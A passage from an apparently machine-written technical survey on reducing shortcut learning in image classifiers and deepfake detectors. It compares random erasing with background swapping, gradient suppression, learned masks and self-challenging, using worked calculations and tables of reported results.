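Compression did matter in the same experiment. A third set of augmentations was like the milder one but compressed each picture once instead of up to three times, and the detector trained with it had an AUC of 0.923. The test pictures had gone through similar repeated compression, so Pellegrini and colleagues were partly matching training to the test. That is reasonable for a detector meant for social media, where files arrive repeatedly compressed.

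Random erasing is unlikely to remove a compression shortcut like the one in DIRE. JPEG compresses a picture in blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, so a 224 × 224 picture has 784 blocks. Erasing a box that covers a fifth of the picture leaves around 600 blocks intact, and even masking 80% of the blocks would leave 157. Compression marks also involve many frequencies, so masking 15% of the frequencies may not hide them either. These points are based on calculation, as none of the studies above tested erasing against a planted compression shortcut.

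A more direct remedy is to compress both classes the same way. The method that swaps rectangles chooses each random change, including JPEG compression, once per pair and applies it to both pictures. Compression added in training then no longer indicates the label, though marks already in the original files could still indicate it.

### Suppressing shortcuts inside the network

Some methods from 2026 suppress the shortcut in the network's features instead of altering the image. In *Suppressing Forgery-Specific Shortcuts for Generalizable Deepfake Detection*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) target features that reveal which program made a fake. They train a linear classifier to identify the program from the detector's features, then use its weights to extract the few directions in feature space that best separate the programs. They treat these directions as the shortcut.

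During training, the method weakens the part of each gradient that points along these directions. If P is the projection onto them and g is the gradient, the update uses g − αPg. For example, if the gradient is (3, 4), the shortcut lies along the first axis, and α = 0.7, the update uses (0.9, 4), so the detector learns the shortcut more slowly. A second version switches off neurons in an already trained detector if they both respond strongly to the program and matter for the decision.

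Wang and colleagues trained Xception on face reenactment, which transfers one person's expressions to another, and tested it on four kinds of fake. The table gives the AUC.

| Test fakes | Ordinary | Suppressed in training | Neurons switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face reenactment | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Face swaps | 0.862 | 0.869 | 0.876 |
| Fully synthesised faces | 0.677 | 0.761 | 0.837 |
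| Edited faces | 0.377 | 0.674 | 0.907 |

The ordinary detector ranked edited faces as more real than actual photographs in more than half of comparisons. Both versions corrected this and performed almost as well as before on the familiar kind of fake. The gains were uneven on other networks. With a ResNet, switching off neurons raised the AUC on edited faces only from 0.403 to 0.406, while suppression in training raised it to 0.605. Wang and colleagues also compared settings for the neuron method on the synthesised faces themselves, so the 0.837 may be too favourable. Unlike random erasing, the approach requires information about which program made each training fake, and the paper does not compare the two methods.

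Content can be suppressed in a similar way. Shuai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *When Detectors Forget Forensics*, found that a CLIP detector trained on faces still grouped pictures by the person shown, and that the pictures it misclassified had more of this identity information in their features. Subtracting part of that information before training a linear classifier raised scores on two unfamiliar face datasets only slightly, from 66.4% to 67.8% and from 65.7% to 67.0%, at the best strength for each. Their full method subtracts the information inside the last four layers while the network trains, and adjusts the strength for each picture. It reached 96.3% accuracy on synthetic pictures, up from 93.6%.

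## When to choose what to erase

Random erasing is easy to apply because it needs no information about the shortcut. But someone who knows that the background misleads the network can change the background, for example from grass to sand, instead of hiding a random part of the picture.

In the two-cue calculation, the background matched the label 95% of the time, and hiding it left the background's weight at 2.94 and the animal shape's weight at 1.73. If the program instead replaces the background in half of the views, drawing the new ones equally from cow and camel pictures, the background matches the label in 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 50% = 72.5% of views. Its weight then falls to log(0.725/0.275) = 0.97. A cow on sand now scores 1.73 − 0.97 = 0.76, so the model classifies it correctly. Replacing the background in just over 22% of views would be enough for the model to do so.

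*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) compared chosen and random edits on photographs of birds. The land or water background matched the type of bird 95% of the time, and a watermark matched it 90% of the time. An ordinary 50-layer ResNet had a worst-group accuracy of 66.5%, which is its accuracy on the combination of right and wrong cues where it did worst. Chosen edits, which swapped backgrounds and added or removed watermarks, raised this to 98.2%. The same number of edits drawn at random from the same library raised it to 76.3%, about a third of the gain.

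This result is only a rough guide to random erasing, because the random edits were not erased boxes. The library also held flips, crops and colour changes, which don't affect either shortcut, and one harmful edit that replaced the bird with a bird of the other class but kept the original label.

### Removing or swapping the background

*Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* (Chang, Adam and Goldenberg, 2021) adds two kinds of altered picture to the training set. One keeps the object and its label but changes the background, for example by shuffling the background's pixels. The other has the object removed and the hole filled to match the surroundings, and the network is trained not to give it the original label. If a cow is removed from a pasture and the network still gives "cow" a probability P, the loss is −log(1 − P), which is 2.30 at P =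 90% and 0.11 at P = 10%. A randomly erased box that covers the whole cow produces a similar picture but keeps the label "cow", so it trains the network to predict "cow" from the pasture.

They trained on about 45,000 ImageNet pictures in nine broad classes. They tested on objects against their original backgrounds, backgrounds from other pictures of the same class, and backgrounds from a different class. The last column of the table shows the difference between the results of the second and third tests.

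| Training | Original background | Same class | Different class | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.0% | 71.0% | 47.5% | 23.5 |
| Object removed | 80.5% | 68.7% | 50.0% | 18.7 |
| Background shuffled | 83.5% | 73.8% | 53.3% | 20.5 |
| Both | 81.2% | 71.5% | 54.2% | 17.3 |

The ordinary network lost 11 points when the new background came from the same class, probably because cutting and pasting leaves artefacts. The difference in the last column excludes most of that effect, so it measures reliance on the background better than accuracy does. By this measure, removing the object reduced reliance more than shuffling the background did, although shuffling gave higher accuracy in all three tests. Chang and colleagues reached the same conclusion by measuring how much a new background raised the probability of that background's class. They think shuffling also helps the network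 learn the objects.

Their method needs an outline of the object, or a box around it, for every picture it alters. Even with a correct outline, a filled hole in the shape of a cow still shows that there was a cow, so they removed rectangles instead. The choice of filling also affects accuracy. When they covered the hole with copies of a nearby piece of background, accuracy on images with backgrounds from a different class fell to 45.9%, lower than with ordinary training.

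Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, reduced the labelling to a few hundred pictures. Their method has four steps:

1. A person lays a 16 × 16 grid over each of these pictures and marks the cells that contain the object.
2. A small network learns from these marks to find the object in the remaining training pictures.
3. A second network, which someone has already trained to fill gaps in pictures, completes the backgrounds.
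4. During training, the program rotates, resizes and shifts each object and pastes it onto a random background.

For Waterbirds, one person marked 287 pictures in a little over four hours. The table gives worst-group accuracy on three datasets. In this version of Waterbirds, every training picture had a matching background. The dog and vehicle datasets contain artificial pictures, and the links between class and background change between training and testing.

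| Training | Waterbirds | Dogs, hardest version | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.4% | 51.3% | 9.5% |
| Mixup, CutMix and colour changes | 15.9% | 19.6% | 2.1% |
| Method of Chang and colleagues | 79.1% | 66.7% | 87.5% |
| Background swapping | 92.2% | 64.3% | 87.2% |

Generic augmentation worsened results on all three datasets. On Waterbirds, the networks trained with and without it had similar validation accuracy, so Roder and Schweighofer rule out underfitting and suspect that the augmentation strengthened the bias towards backgrounds. CutMix had the same effect on UrbanCars. Roder and Schweighofer applied the three augmentations together and did not test random erasing, so the result is only weak evidence about erasing itself.

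With background swapping, accuracy falls only slightly when annotators include too much around the bird, but it drops sharply when they mark only the cells that the bird fills completely. This is probably because parts of the bird then stay in the "background" and end up behind birds of the other class. Masks that are too large are therefore safer than masks that are too small. The quality of the filling mattered less here than in the 2021 study, and filling each gap with the picture's average colour lowered accuracy by only about two points.

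Pasting can also put objects in absurd places or at the wrong scale. It does not remove shortcuts on the object, because a watermark across a carton is pasted along with the carton.

### Missed shortcuts and bad edits

Correcting one shortcut can lower accuracy on images where another is misleading. When Alavi swapped only the backgrounds, worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4%, but accuracy on birds with a matching background and a misleading watermark fell from 97.3% to 93.5%.

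This can happen even if the watermark's weight doesn't increase. Suppose the cows and camels also wear ear tags that match the label 90% of the time, which gives the tag a weight of log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. A cow on grass with a camel's tag scores 1.73 + 2.94 − 2.20 = 2.47, so the model classifies it correctly. After training with swapped backgrounds, the grass has no weight and no longer offsets the tag, so the score falls to 1.73 − 2.20 = −0.47 and the model misclassifies the cow.

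Edits that accidentally change the object are a more serious danger. If the bird always indicates the right class and the remaining watermark does so 90% of the time, the bird is the better cue only while fewer than 10% of the edited pictures show the wrong bird. Alavi predicted this limit, but it was too high because the smaller class made up only 21% of the pictures, and a corrected calculation gave 3%. In the experiment, a 5% rate of bad edits reduced worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. When both shortcuts were edited, the corrected limit was 21%.

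A user should check a random sample of the edits by eye. In Alavi's procedure, this check removed the edit that swapped the birds. Worst-group accuracy was 98.2% with the check and 85.6% without it.

Edits can also be too weak. When a generative model made the edits from written instructions, worst-group accuracy was only 78.9%. Across the datasets, 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the type of background.

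### Masking the parts that do not matter

With only class labels for training, a network can also learn which parts of an image to use. In *AIM* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025), small added networks produce a mask of zeros and ones for the feature maps at several depths. The network multiplies each map by its mask, and the classifier uses only what remains. In the hardest tests, an extra penalty pushes the masks to keep a set share of positions, such as 25% (49 of the 196 positions in a 14 × 14 map). Unlike random erasing, the masks stay in place after training, and they add 2% to 24% to the computation, depending on the network and the depth.

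The table shows worst-group accuracy on two versions of Waterbirds, with masks that keep about 25% of positions.

| Network | Background matches in 95%, ordinary | With masks | Background always matches, ordinary | With masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-tiny | 81.6% | 92.7% | 39.6% | 74.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 71.1% | 76.0% | 41.3% | 52.2% |
| ResNet-101 | 77.6% | 82.4% | 36.5% | 38.1% |

The masks helped all three networks when 5% of the training pictures were exceptions. With no exceptions, the masks helped ConvNeXt-tiny a lot and ResNet-101 hardly at all. The gain for ResNet-50 varied widely between runs and disappeared when the masks covered fewer layers.

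This inconsistency is expected. If the background always matches the bird, a mask that keeps only the water gives as low a training loss as one that keeps only the bird. The outcome therefore depends on which features the network already extracts easily.

The heat maps would not have shown which masks worked. With one setting on the 95% version, the share of ConvNeXt-tiny's heat map on the bird fell from 68.3% to 63.0%, while worst-group accuracy rose from 81.6% to 90.7%.

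People can remove the ambiguity by marking what matters. In *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) had annotators mark the robot and the objects relevant to its task in the first frame of a video. Software then tracked these through the remaining frames to produce masks, and a small network learned to predict such masks. The researchers used the network's masks while fine-tuning a large robot model (training it further on a particular task). They added a loss that penalises the model when its attention differs from the mask, rather than erasing anything, and the finished model runs without masks.

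Sun and colleagues tested a robot arm on five tasks, such as assembling a drawer and folding cloth, with 30 attempts at each. With distractions added, such as spare furniture parts or an open cupboard door, the ordinary model succeeded in 40 of 150 attempts and the model trained with masks in 80. Without distractions, the figures were 90 and 103. The distractions were new to the robot and did not reverse a known shortcut, so part of the gain may come from coping better with clutter. They expect the method to fail when it is unclear which objects matter, when something hides them, or when the scene is unlike those the annotators marked.

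Pulling a network's attention towards an object does not guarantee that the network uses the object well. Chang and colleagues also tried strongly penalising sensitivity to the background. The heat maps matched the objects about as well as they did with shuffled backgrounds, but accuracy on images with backgrounds from a different class was 45.9%, compared with 53.3% with shuffling.

### Discarding the strongest features

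Huang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Challenging Improves Cross-Domain Generalization*, let the network's own gradients decide what to erase. For each picture, their method, Representation Self-Challenging, works on the last feature map of a ResNet, a 7 × 7 grid with 512 values in each cell:

1. The program computes the gradient of the correct class's score with respect to every value, which measures how strongly a small change in that value would affect the score.
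2. It averages the gradients in each cell and picks the top p% of cells.
3. It sets all values in those cells to zero and trains the network on the rest.

Erasing a share p of the 49 cells removes 16 of them if p is 33%. The aim is to make the network learn from other evidence after it has found the easiest. A small p changes little, while a large one may leave nothing to learn from.

The user doesn't need to know anything about the shortcut, and the method adds little computation. But the gradient doesn't show whether the strongest feature is a shortcut. If the network relies mostly on a cow's muzzle, the method removes the muzzle and encourages the network to learn the grass. If it relies on grass that fills 35 of the 49 cells, at least 19 cells of grass remain. The method can therefore target a small dominant shortcut better than a random box can, but like a random box, it leaves much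 of a large one visible.

Huang and colleagues reported significant gains on unfamiliar data with Self-Challenging, but later tests did not reproduce them. *Domain Generalization via Rationale Invariance* (2023) lists results for a 50-layer ResNet on five benchmarks, in which the model is trained on some sources and tested on another. The average accuracy was 62.7% with Self-Challenging and 63.3% with ordinary training. On PACS, the scores were 85.2% and 85.5%, respectively.

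*A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) reports that an 18-layer network scored 80.5% against 79.8% on PACS, and 75.4% against 75.8% on VLCS, which combines four photograph collections. Training on PACS took 25 minutes instead of 24. These tests used default settings, so careful tuning might improve the results. Without tuning, the method is unlikely to help much.

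### When random augmentations undo one another

Random changes to the same picture can also work against each other. Cho and Chunara (2025) argue in *Dealing with the Evil Twins* that two such changes may push many of a network's weights in opposite directions, so that learning from one undoes learning from the other.

In one experiment, a network was trained on handwritten digits rotated by 45°, retrained on the digits at a second angle, and then tested on the first set again. Accuracy was 98.7% when the two angles were the same, 92.1% when they differed by 30° and 25.2% when they differed by 90°. Meanwhile, the share of weights whose gradients had opposite signs for the two sets rose from 26% to 34%. The drop in accuracy is probably smaller in ordinary training, which mixes different augmentations throughout instead of finishing with one before starting the next.

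Their remedy is to save a copy of the weights at regular intervals, later find the 80% of weights that have changed most since that copy, and replace each with the average of its saved and current values. For example, a weight that has moved from 0.2 to 0.6 becomes 0.4. The table shows average accuracy when a network trains on one source and is tested on the others. RandAugment supplied the random changes to the images. The Office-Home dataset contains everyday objects in four styles.

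| Training | PACS | Office-Home | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.4% | 53.9% | 76.9% |
| RandAugment | 49.5% | 50.0% | 72.4% |
| RandAugment with averaged weights | 58.4% | 59.5% | 78.2% |

On two of the three benchmarks, RandAugment alone did worse than ordinary training, but RandAugment with weight averaging did better. Averaging might help any network, though, and the main comparison doesn't include a network trained with averaging but without RandAugment. Cho and Chunara also did not test erasing separately, so it is unclear whether erased boxes in different places conflict as rotations do.

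### Choosing a method

The table lists a remedy and a test for each of several common kinds of shortcut. Its entries on style mixing and frequency masking are based on the earlier tests with new styles and generated images.

| Shortcut | Is random erasing likely to help? | What to try instead | Test to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small mark near the centre, such as a watermark | Somewhat | Add the mark to training pictures of every class | Add the mark to pictures of the wrong class and count false alarms |
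| Small mark in a corner | Hardly, especially if the box must stay inside the picture | Crop out the corner, or add the mark to every class | The same, with the mark in its usual corner |
| Background | Unlikely | Swap backgrounds, with masks drawn slightly too large | Put the same object on backgrounds from its own class and from others |
| Clothing, when people change it | Somewhat | Swap the pixels of the clothes | Search for the same people in different clothes |
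| Colour or camera style | Unlikely, and it may do harm | Change colours or mix styles | Hold out one camera or style |
| Trace of a single image generator | Hardly | Mask frequencies | Use new generators, with real and generated pictures compressed alike |
| Several known shortcuts | Only with those a box can hide | Edit all of them and check a sample of the edits | Try every combination of right and wrong cues |
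| Unknown | Hard to predict | Add pictures from more sources, or try learned masks | Train with and without erasing, and test on a new source |
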